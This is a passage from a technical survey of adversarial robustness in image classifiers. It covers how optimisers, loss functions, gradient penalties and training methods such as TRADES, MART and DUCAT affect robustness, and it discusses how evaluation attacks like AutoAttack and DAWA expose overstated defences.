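The final network was noticeably more robust than the first under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses logits, so saturated probabilities can't explain the gain. But between epochs 935 and 10,000, robust accuracy improved little or not at all at some perturbation budgets, although the normalised margin more than doubled. With a constant step size, the normalised margin reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs, so ordinary training would provide only a small part of this limited benefit.

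### A margin in the wrong norm

Most attacks in this field have an L-infinity budget, and a classifier with a large L2 margin can still be vulnerable to them. Suppose there are two training pictures, one from each class, that differ from mid-grey by the same amounts in opposite directions. One pixel value differs from grey by 0.4, and the other 3,071 differ by only 0.008, about two brightness steps. The classifier with the largest L2 margin weights each pixel value in proportion to its difference from grey. Its boundary is at an L2 distance of 0.60 from each picture, but an L-infinity distance of only 0.014, less than half the usual budget of 8/255. A classifier that used only the first pixel value would have a distance of 0.4 in both norms.

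For linear classifiers, the choice of optimiser determines which distance training favours. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combined earlier results on steepest descent with the duality between norms and obtained this correspondence:

| Optimiser | Norm of the weights in the margin | Attack norm with the largest distance |
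|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | L2 | L2 |
| Coordinate descent, which changes one weight per step | L1 | L-infinity |
| Sign gradient descent, which changes all weights equally | L-infinity | L1 |

On the two grey pictures, coordinate descent would always change the weight of the first pixel value, because the loss is steepest with respect to that weight. It would therefore find the more robust classifier.

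Networks are often trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Soudry and colleagues had already found a small dataset on which Adam did not reach the largest L2 margin. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that Adam maximises the L-infinity margin in linear logistic regression. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this result to smooth homogeneous networks trained with a decaying step size.

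The "L-infinity" in "L-infinity margin" refers to the norm of the weights, not the attack. In a linear classifier, this margin corresponds to resistance against L1 attacks, so Adam's preference is even less suited to resisting L-infinity attacks than gradient descent's is. The result also assumes that Adam runs without its stability constant, a small number that prevents division by zero. With the constant, earlier work summarised in *Flavors of Margin* (2024) found that Adam has the same L2 preference as gradient descent, probably because the constant makes up most of the divisor once the gradients are tiny.

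### Low-rank features and the bias term

Even the L2 margin can be poor if the classifier has a bias term $b$, so that its score is $w \cdot x + b$. Gradient descent treats $b$ as one more weight and tends towards a small $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas maximising the L2 margin requires only a small $\|w\|^2$.

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, showed that this matters when the data vary in only a few directions and lie far from the origin. They proved that the resulting margin is at most

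$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/\gamma^2 + B^2 \sum_k \Delta_k^2}} ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the best possible margin, $B$ is the learned bias after a suitable rescaling, and the $\Delta_k$ are the data's fixed offsets in the directions in which they don't vary.

Suppose the two classes are single points at (21, 5) and (19, 5). The best boundary is the vertical line halfway between them, at a distance of 1 from each. This line needs a large bias, so cross-entropy favours a tilted line that passes close to the origin and lies only 0.25 from each point. Subtracting the mean of the data before training would remove the problem in this example.

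This possibility is harder to rule out inside a network, where the last layer classifies features that the earlier layers produce. On a two-class CIFAR-10 task, Nar and colleagues found that the 84 features occupied only two dimensions after gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or batch normalisation, about 20 dimensions held almost all the variation.

Their remedy is to train on differences between the features of opposite classes, which cancels any shared offset. They proved that, for linear classifiers, a logistic loss on these differences leads to the largest L2 margin. In a deep network, the same loss did not produce a large margin in pixel space, because the layers could still turn a small change to the image into a large change in the features. A squared loss that pulls each difference in scores towards 1 did better, and PGD then failed on most of the images. This is weak evidence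 of a real gain, because PGD has often failed on vulnerable networks with unusual losses.

### Robust networks that training misses

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that the preference for a large normalised margin can itself lead to a fragile network. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss. In the simplest case, the $m$ training examples are vectors of length $\sqrt{d}$ at right angles to each other, where $d$ is the number of input values.

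A robust network exists for such data. It gives every example its own neuron, which stays at zero for all the others, so an attacker has to move an example by a distance comparable to $\sqrt{d}$ to change its class. In the networks that satisfy the KKT conditions, however, changes along many training examples add up in the output. An attacker can therefore take a small step along

$$\sum_i y_i x_i ,$$

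which uses all $m$ directions at once. If each needs to contribute only about $1/m$ of the total effect, the step has a length of about $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 3,072 input values and 1,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, that is 1.8 instead of 55. The same step, with its sign reversed for the other class, changes the prediction for every training example.

The theorem requires fewer examples than there are values in each input, or at least few examples that lie exactly on the margin. In experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the step still fooled the network on almost all examples when the dataset was much larger. The result shows that maximising a margin in weight space need not increase the distance from examples to the decision boundary, though it does not apply directly to deep image classifiers.

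*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, on data that form clusters, the same kind of training produces networks that generalise well but are not robust. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to each neuron learning an average of several cluster centres instead of a single one, which an attacker can exploit by moving the input in the direction opposite to the average. With $k$ clusters, the trained network withstands only changes of size up to about $\sqrt{d/k}$, although $\sqrt{d}$ is achievable.

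Two changes restore robustness in theory. Li and colleagues proved that training the network to predict the cluster, not just the class, makes it learn the cluster centres separately. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that replacing ReLU with a polynomial version has a similar effect. The first change adds information to the labels and the second alters the network, so the shape of the loss alone does not determine whether gradient descent finds the robust solution.

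### Squared loss

Squared loss has a minimum at finite weights, so the logits don't grow without limit. In a linear classifier with more weights than examples, gradient descent on this loss from zero reaches the weights with the smallest $\|w\|_2$ that give every example a score of exactly 1 or −1, according to its class. The largest-margin classifier, which cross-entropy approaches in the limit, has the smallest $\|w\|_2$ for which every score is at least 1 on the correct side. The squared-loss condition is stricter, so its solution can't have a smaller norm, and its L2 margin of $1/\|w\|_2$ can't be larger. However, squared loss may reach its solution much sooner.

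ReLU networks behave differently from linear classifiers even with one or two neurons. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that, on high-dimensional data, gradient descent on squared loss selects a data-dependent subset of the training examples, and measures how far the resulting solution is from the one with the smallest norm.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved in *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* that, for separable classes and extremely wide networks, squared loss keeps the boundary at least a constant L2 distance from the data. They add that this implies L-infinity robustness, but their inequality multiplies by $\sqrt{d}$ where it should divide. On CIFAR-10, the guaranteed L-infinity distance is therefore about 55 times smaller than the L2 distance.

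The experiments used squared loss with one target vector per class, and the vectors were spaced as far apart as possible. The table gives accuracy in percent with a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network and dataset | Training loss | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Squared | 95.0 | 30.5 | 4.1 |
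| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 93.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Squared | 95.0 | 37.5 | 5.4 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 79.8 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | Squared | 78.9 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Squared | 79.7 | 6.5 | 2.7 |

Squared loss improved the CIFAR-10 wide network's accuracy by 36 points under PGD but only five under AutoAttack. It kept a small lead in all four comparisons, so it may slightly increase the distance to the decision boundary. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to zero, while PGD still left the squared-loss wide network with 7.9% on CIFAR-10. Hu and colleagues call the robustness advantage significant, which is true only of the PGD results.

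Separating classes well in feature space doesn't ensure that images lie far from the decision boundary. Late in ordinary training, the features of each class tend to gather around one point, and these points form a regular simplex, a pattern called neural collapse. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023) found that small adversarial changes to an image move its features from one corner of the simplex to another.

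### Penalising the input gradient

A designer who doesn't want to rely on implicit regularisation can add a penalty on the input gradient. The penalty follows from the same straight-line approximation as FGSM. Under an L-infinity budget, the worst loss near a picture is approximately

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon \, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 ,$$

so training can minimise the right-hand side without running an attack. It does have to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a second backward pass.

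Drucker and Le Cun penalised input gradients in 1992, using double backpropagation to improve generalisation, and Ross and Doshi-Velez applied such a penalty to adversarial robustness in 2017. Finlay and Oberman (2019) replaced the second differentiation with a discrete approximation to make the method practical for larger networks. But in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) judged that no earlier penalty of this kind had been competitive with adversarial training on ImageNet.

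They trained a Swin transformer, a modern image classifier, on unattacked ImageNet pictures with the loss

$$0.8\, L + 1.2\, \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma} \|\nabla_x L\|_1 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 4/255, and $\sigma = 0.225$ accounts for the rescaling of pixel values before they enter the network. The comparison network had the same design and trained on pictures attacked with three steps of PGD. Both started from pretrained weights. These are their accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent:

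| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

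The activation function largely explains why earlier attempts had done worse. ReLU has a slope of either 0 or 1, so a ReLU network's input gradient jumps as the weights change, and the optimiser gets no warning of the jumps. GELU and SiLU have similar shapes but bend smoothly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues swapped the activations in a ResNet-50 and kept the training recipe the same:

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
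|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 31.6 |
| GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 33.4 |

Smooth activations added about 23 points with the penalty but only one or two with adversarial training.

### Why a penalty can move the boundary

With two classes, the penalty is proportional to

$$(1 - p_y)\, \|\nabla_x m\|_1 ,$$

where $m$ is the logit margin. Flattening the output of a finished network shrinks only the first factor and leaves the boundary in place. During training, the optimiser can also change the layers so that $m$ varies less with the pixels. If the second factor shrinks faster than $m$ itself, the first-order boundary distance grows.

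The optimiser could still lower the penalty by making the network overconfident, but this works only on pictures that the network classifies correctly. On a misclassified picture, $1 - p_y$ approaches 1 as the logits grow and $\|\nabla_x m\|_1$ grows with them, so both the penalty and cross-entropy rise. Training also used label smoothing, which discourages very large logit gaps. Both effects make saturation less likely but don't rule it out, so attacks are still needed to test for it.

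On an ordinary ResNet-50, for example, ten steps of PGD failed on 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet images, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of those. The L1 norm of the input gradient averaged 0.03 on the images where PGD failed, compared with 3,021 where it succeeded.

The evidence for a real gain is far stronger for the Swin transformer trained with the penalty than for squared loss, although Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for this network. Doubling the steps of AutoAttack's gradient attacks lowered its accuracy by only 0.02 points, and adding further losses and attacks lowered it by 0.08. Its accuracy was 63.6% on examples transferred from the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under direct PGD, and it fell smoothly to zero as the budget grew.

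The penalty controls the gradient only at the original picture, which probably explains the remaining gap to adversarial training. On clean pictures, the penalised and adversarially trained networks had the same average L2 gradient length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Along the direction of an attack, the gradient and the curvature grew faster in the penalised network.

On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a smaller network trained with the penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.1% for its adversarially trained counterpart. That counterpart was a weak baseline, since the TRADES network that Yu and colleagues tested reached 53.1%. The penalty nearly matched adversarial training here, but it may fall further behind better-tuned versions.

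Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction instead of its size. They trained the Swin transformer to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the picture, and it kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. When they aligned only the gradient's absolute values, the network met the objective with gradients that flipped sign rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and it did not become robust. Recognisable gradients had also been a poor guide to the robustness of the CrossMax defence.

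## Output functions and losses in adversarial training

A gradient penalty estimates the worst loss within the budget from the slope at the original picture. Adversarial training searches for that loss with an attack instead, and trains the network on the pictures that the attack returns. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a minimisation over the weights $\theta$ of a maximisation over the perturbations $\delta_i$:

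$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} L\big(z_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) .$$

Each training step approximates the two parts in turn:

1. Run PGD against the current weights on every picture in the batch, often for ten steps.
2. Hold the attacked pictures fixed and compute the loss on them with their original labels.
3. Change the weights to lower this loss.

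Step 2 does not account for how new weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by a maximum, justifies this shortcut if the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD usually only comes close to it.

The loss therefore affects both step 1, where its logit gradient $g$ determines the perturbation through $J^\top g$, and step 3, where $g$ enters the weight gradient. A loss that saturates works poorly in both steps, because the attack barely changes the images and the network then trains on nearly clean ones. The two steps don't have to share a loss, and some variants of adversarial training use a different one for each.

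### Current records

The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench at a budget of 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It is a very large WideResNet trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 real ones, and it has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. The leading CIFAR-100 network, which used 50 million synthetic images, reaches 42.67% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, the adversarially trained Swin transformer of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, for example, reaches 56.1%.

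A gain under AutoAttack can disappear under an adaptive attack, even for a leading network. MeanSparse, a method from 2024, adds an operator that removes small variations in a trained network's features. It raised the leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that approximated the operator's gradient lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. RobustBench records the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose to 44.78% under AutoAttack and fell to 42.25% under the adaptive attack.

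### TRADES and MART

Hongyang Zhang and colleagues proposed TRADES in 2019. It trains on clean pictures with cross-entropy and adds a penalty when an attack changes the output:

$$L_{\text{CE}}(z(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+\delta)\big) .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k / p'_k)$, is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they differ more. A larger $\beta$ gives stability more weight relative to clean accuracy.

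The gradient of the TRADES divergence with respect to the attacked picture's logits is $p(x+\delta) - p(x)$. Cross-entropy would give $p(x+\delta) - y$, so TRADES replaces the one-hot label $y$ with the network's output on the clean picture. Suppose the network gives cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on a clean picture of a cat, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 after an attack. The cross-entropy gradient is (−0.6, 0.5, 0.1). The TRADES gradient is smaller, at (−0.2, 0.2, 0), because it pulls the attacked cat probability back to 0.6 rather than to 1.

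Some adversarial training losses penalise differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of these losses. If the network misclassifies the clean picture, the penalty pulls its output on the attacked picture towards the same mistake.

MART, another variant, addresses the problem by giving misclassified pictures a heavier penalty:

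$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\!\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda \, \big(1 - p_y(x)\big) \, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x')\big) .$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked picture, which MART finds with ordinary cross-entropy. The second term acts directly on the strongest wrong class.

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained networks with all these methods on the same schedule, so the comparison is fairly controlled. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, averaged over three runs. Plain adversarial training means PGD on cross-entropy in both roles.

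| Network and training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, plain | 82.92 | 50.34 | 46.74 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 79.67 | 51.88 | 47.62 |
| ResNet-18, MART | 77.93 | 52.83 | 46.70 |
| WideResNet-28-10, plain | 87.49 | 54.37 | 50.96 |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 85.35 | 56.17 | 51.88 |
| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 82.78 | 57.47 | 50.89 |

MART appears to add two to three points of accuracy under PGD but adds none under AutoAttack. TRADES still gains about 0.9 points under AutoAttack but loses two to three points of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran the same comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Over all six pairs of network and dataset, TRADES gained an average of 1.0 points over plain training under PGD and 0.2 under AutoAttack, while MART gained 2.2 and 0.3.

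### Can TRADES mask its own gradients?

The form of the TRADES penalty makes gradient masking possible. The divergence and its gradient are both zero when the attacked image equals the clean one, so the training attack has to start from a slightly perturbed image. If the attack then misses the points where the output changes, the penalty stays low, much as the training loss could stay low for the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained against single-step attacks.

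The figures above show little sign of this. On ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack is 4.3 points lower than under PGD for TRADES, and 3.6 points lower for plain training. Yu, Xu and colleagues found a gap of only about two points for the TRADES network they tested in 2025. Outright masking usually produces gaps of tens of points. But these results come from a few networks with standard settings, and a different $\beta$, learning rate or dataset could change them. Anyone who selects a TRADES network by its accuracy under a short PGD attack should therefore also run a stronger one.

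MART's gap is wider, at 6.1 points on ResNet-18 and 6.6 on the larger network. Its loss evidently makes PGD on cross-entropy less effective without making more images robust.

### Fixing the length of features and weights

Hypersphere embedding, which Pang and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the logits themselves during adversarial training. In an ordinary last layer, the logit for class $k$ is the product of a weight vector $w_k$ and the picture's feature vector $f$. Hypersphere embedding divides both by their lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle $\theta_k$ between them:

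$$z_k = s \cos\theta_k = s \, \frac{w_k \cdot f}{\|w_k\| \, \|f\|} .$$

The constant $s$ sets the scale. During training, the method also subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct class's cosine, so this cosine must exceed those of the other classes by more before the loss becomes small.

Longer features or weights no longer affect the logits, so the optimiser can't lower the loss by inflating them. It has to turn the features towards the correct class's vector. The training attack benefits as well, because the gradient of each cosine with respect to $f$ is perpendicular to $f$:

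$$\nabla_f \cos\theta_k = \frac{1}{\|f\|} \left( \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \cos\theta_k \, \frac{f}{\|f\|} \right) .$$

An attack on an ordinary last layer may use part of its perturbation budget to shorten the feature vector, which shrinks all the logits but doesn't change their order if the layer has no bias term. When the features are normalised, the loss doesn't depend on their length, so it has zero gradient in that direction.

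The value of $s$ still affects robustness tests. Two logits can differ by at most $2s$, which is 30 when $s = 15$. At that value, the wrong classes' probabilities never round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but the correct class's entry in the logit gradient can still round to zero. With a very small $s$, the output is flat, as in the learned codes of Chou and Chen. An attack can avoid both problems by targeting the cosines directly.

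Normalisation, like fixed class targets, doesn't limit how far a change to the pixels can rotate the feature vector, so any gain in robustness depends on what the network learns from the adversarial examples.

### One-versus-rest losses and softer labels

A one-versus-rest loss applies binary cross-entropy to separate sigmoids, as in the earlier table of logit gradients:

$$L_{\text{OVR}} = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \neq y} \log(1 + e^{z_k}) .$$

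The one-versus-rest loss keeps pushing the classes apart for longer than cross-entropy does. For two classes with logits $m/2$ and $-m/2$, the logit margin is $m$, and the difference between the two entries of the logit gradient measures how hard the loss pushes the margin up. This difference is $2\sigma(-m)$ for cross-entropy and $2\sigma(-m/2)$ for the one-versus-rest loss. At a margin of 4, these are 0.036 and 0.238, so the one-versus-rest loss pushes more than six times as hard.

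SOVR, a 2023 method by Kanai and colleagues, switches from cross-entropy to the one-versus-rest loss for the images closest to being misclassified. Wang and colleagues list its accuracy under AutoAttack as 49.4% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 2.7 points above what they got with plain adversarial training. The two figures come from different studies with different training recipes, so part of the gap may not be due to the loss.

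Giving more weight to the pictures near the boundary isn't enough by itself. GAIRAT, a method from 2021, does this while keeping cross-entropy, and it scored 33.4% under AutoAttack in the same list, 13 points below plain training.

Mild label smoothing has the opposite effect, since it stops increasing the correct class's lead once that lead is moderate. One argument for softer labels in adversarial training is that no network can confidently classify every point within the perturbation budget of an image near the decision boundary. One-hot labels may therefore lead the network to memorise the attacked training images. Robust accuracy on new images then falls late in training, a problem known as robust overfitting.

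Several methods produce softer labels from a network's own predictions instead of spreading a fixed share over all classes. Wang and colleagues list AutoAttack accuracies for three such methods, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: 49.4% for TE, 50.4% for ADR, and 52.1% for a combination of distillation and weight averaging. These are 2.7 to 5.4 points above their plain baseline. The last method also averages the network's weights during training, so its score can't be attributed to softer labels alone.

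These methods keep their scores under AutoAttack, whereas heavy smoothing without adversarial training left almost no robust accuracy in tests by Fu and colleagues. Most of the robustness comes from the adversarial training images, and the labels adjust how the network fits them. Temperature has a similar role in the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, but only PGD results support the gain there.

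### BETA's two objectives

Robey applied the case for separate attack and defence objectives to training itself, as a non-zero-sum game. The resulting method, BETA, gives each role its own loss:

1. For every wrong class $j$, run an attack that maximises $z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$ within the budget.
2. Keep the perturbation that reaches the highest value for any $j$.
3. Update the weights with cross-entropy on the resulting picture.

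BETA takes more computing time than plain adversarial training. With ten classes it needs nine attacks per image instead of one, and with 1,000 classes it needs 999. The benefit depends on how often PGD on cross-entropy produces a poor perturbation. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that Yu, Xu and colleagues tested, switching from cross-entropy to a better attack loss typically exposed one to three more errors per 100 images. If the same holds during training, most attacked images would already be close to the worst case, and BETA would change the training signal only moderately.

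### An extra output for every class

Wang and colleagues proposed DUCAT, a more radical change to the output layer. It gives a network with $K$ classes $2K$ logits by adding a dummy class for each real one. If the largest logit belongs to the dummy class for "cat", for example, the defence returns "cat".

Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of adversarial training. For more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, either all four networks resisted PGD or all four failed. They conclude from this that it may be wrong to train a network to put clean and attacked images in the same class. A simpler explanation for the overlap is that some images may be hard for any network of this size.

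DUCAT trains on clean and attacked pictures together, with different labels:

| Training picture | Label on cat | Label on dummy cat |
|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Attacked cat | 0 | 1 |

In an early trial, clean images had one-hot labels. That network did very well under ten-step PGD, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack. With the softer labels, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scored 58.6% under AutoAttack and 88.8% on clean images, compared with 46.7% and 82.9% for plain adversarial training. Improving both without extra data would have been remarkable.

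### How the dummy outputs misled AutoAttack

The trouble lies in what counts as an error. An ordinary attack on a picture of a cat succeeds when any other logit exceeds the cat logit. Against DUCAT, raising the dummy cat achieves nothing, because the defence turns it back into cat. The real condition for an error is

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{k \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_k .$$

The training labels make the dummy cat the easiest other class for an attack on a cat image to reach. On a clean cat image, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the dummy cat logit by $\log(0.75/0.25)$, or about 1.1, and exceeds every other logit by as much as possible. Suppose the real logits for cat, dog and truck are 4, 1 and 0, and their dummies have logits of 2.9, 0 and −1. The input gradient of cross-entropy weights each class other than cat by its probability, so the dummy cat receives 78% of the weight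 on those classes. This share grows as the dummy cat's logit rises. The attack therefore mostly pushes the image towards the dummy cat, a change that the defence will undo.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, re-tested the defence with a loss that aims at both outputs:

$$\alpha \, L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y\right) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(\frac{z}{\Delta},\, y+K\right), \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})\big) .$$

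As in MIFPE, $\Delta$ is the gap between the two largest logits. The weight $\alpha$ shifts the attack to whichever of the two outputs is larger, and the constant $c$ sets how abruptly it switches. A gradual switch worked better than an abrupt one. The longer, 1,000-step version of the attack also targets specific wrong classes and their dummies.

The next table combines both studies' results for ResNet-18, in percent. Consistency training is a variant that trains the model to give similar outputs for two differently altered and attacked versions of a picture.

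| Dataset and base method | Clean, base | Clean, DUCAT | AutoAttack, base | AutoAttack, DUCAT | DAWA, DUCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain | 82.9 | 88.8 | 46.7 | 58.6 | 29.5 |
| CIFAR-10, MART | 77.9 | 80.7 | 46.7 | 50.2 | 39.8 |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 83.4 | 89.5 | 47.7 | 57.2 | 31.3 |
| CIFAR-100, plain | 56.6 | 70.7 | 25.0 | 25.2 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 49.8 | 56.7 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 17.3 |
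| CIFAR-100, consistency | 58.5 | 72.3 | 25.4 | 25.7 | 14.2 |

For the first network, Yu, Feng and colleagues also plot a second pair of figures, 56.8% under AutoAttack and 26.4% under DAWA. They don't explain why the two pairs differ, but both support the same conclusion. DUCAT raised clean accuracy but left every network 7 to 17 points less robust than its base method did, so the trade-off it was supposed to relax is still there.

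The other attacks in the re-test support this explanation. On the first CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 62.7%, while an attack on the logit margin reduced it only to 73.0%. The margin attack is usually at least as strong, but it pushes only towards the class with the largest competing logit, which here is often the harmless dummy class. Cross-entropy puts at least some weight on the real wrong classes. DAWA reduced accuracy further in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

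Even 29.5% may be too high, because the two largest logits are often those of a class and its own dummy. Dividing by a tiny gap between them leaves the real wrong classes with almost no weight. A simpler attack would first replace each class's logit and its dummy's logit with the larger of the two. The resulting $K$ scores give the same predictions as the defence, and existing margin attacks can use them without modification.

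### The defence's case and the warning signs

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the re-test, but they addressed the objection in their original study. They argue that white-box access covers the architecture, parameters, gradients and training data, but not the final step that maps dummies back to classes. A developer could shuffle the order of the dummies, and an attacker would then have to query the model to infer which dummy belongs to which class.

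This protection is weak. An attacker with the network and a few labelled pictures can start an attack on a picture of a cat and see which extra output rises. Repeating this for ten classes is easy. A white-box attacker is also usually defined as knowing the defence mechanism.

They also tried targeted PGD, with a random real or dummy class as the target, and found it weaker than untargeted PGD. Attacking one random target per picture is a poor test of robustness to the easiest of the nine wrong classes, as the attacks on the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss had shown. Under attacks aimed at a random real class, plain adversarial training kept 73.0% accuracy and the DUCAT version 70.2%, the reverse of their ranking under untargeted attacks.

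The results at larger perturbation budgets were a second warning sign. Under AutoAttack at 32/255, plain training had 0.4% accuracy and DUCAT had 6.7%. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as better generalisation to unseen attacks. An unusually slow fall in accuracy can also mean that the attack is missing adversarial examples, and the re-test at 8/255 makes that explanation more likely.

### What no classifier can achieve

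Some adversarial risk is unavoidable with any network, output function or training method. If an attacker can make a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog identical, any classifier must give both the same output. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) calculates the lowest possible average loss under attack for a given set of pictures. It extends earlier work on classification error to cross-entropy, squared error and other losses.

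For cross-entropy with a fixed budget, each of the $n$ pictures receives a number $\psi_i$, the probability that a classifier can guarantee to its correct class under attack. The best classifier solves

$$\min_{\psi} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \log \psi_i \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_{i \in A} \psi_i \le 1$$

for every group $A$ of pictures from different classes whose budgets share a point. The constraint holds because the probabilities at the shared point can't add up to more than 1.

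Suppose one cat shares a point with each of three dogs. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1/4 for the cat and 3/4 for each dog, for an average loss of 0.56. The classification error, which García Trillos and García Trillos define as 1 minus the probability of the correct class, is lowest when those probabilities are 0 for the cat and 1 for each dog, for an average of 0.25. Both solutions predict dog at the shared points and misclassify the cat, but the cross-entropy solution is less confident.

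Since $1 - \psi \le -\log \psi$, the bound for the classification error also holds for cross-entropy but is looser (0.25 against 0.56 in this example). The best output for squared error can give some classes a probability of exactly zero, as sparsemax does, but this never happens with cross-entropy.

The experiments use only 60 artificial points in a plane and 200 MNIST images of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The bounds rise with the budget, and the cross-entropy bound is higher than the classification-error bound. The solver did not converge for cross-entropy at large L-infinity budgets, and the experiments do not compare the bounds with the losses of trained networks.

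These bounds depend on the data and the budget, so a new loss can bring a network closer to the best achievable robust accuracy but can't raise that limit. For photographs, the limit on a finite sample is probably far above the accuracy that networks now reach. With a budget of 8/255, a picture of a cat and a picture of a dog can be changed into the same image only if each of their 3,072 values differs by at most 16/255, which should almost never happen. The bounds therefore don't explain why the best CIFAR-10 network fails on a quarter of the pictures under attack.

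### Loss choice beside data, size and the training attack

The table compares the effects of different changes on accuracy under AutoAttack, for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Change | Effect, in points | Basis for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES or MART instead of plain training | −0.1 to +0.9 | Same study and schedule |
| One-versus-rest loss (SOVR) | +2.7 | Different studies |
| Softer labels | +2.7 to +5.4 | Different studies, one with weight averaging |
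| PGD instead of a single-step attack in training | about +3.5 | Different studies |
| WideResNet-28-10 instead of ResNet-18 | +4.2 | Same study and schedule |
| 300 million synthetic images and a much larger network | about +23 over WideResNet-28-10 | Different studies |

In the controlled comparisons, changing the loss improved robust accuracy by at most one point, while using a larger network improved it by about four. The gains from one-versus-rest losses and softer labels look larger, but they are measured against baselines from other work, and other training details can change robust accuracy by several points. DAJAT, for instance, reached 52.5% on ResNet-18, almost 6 points above the plain baseline, mainly through stronger data augmentation.

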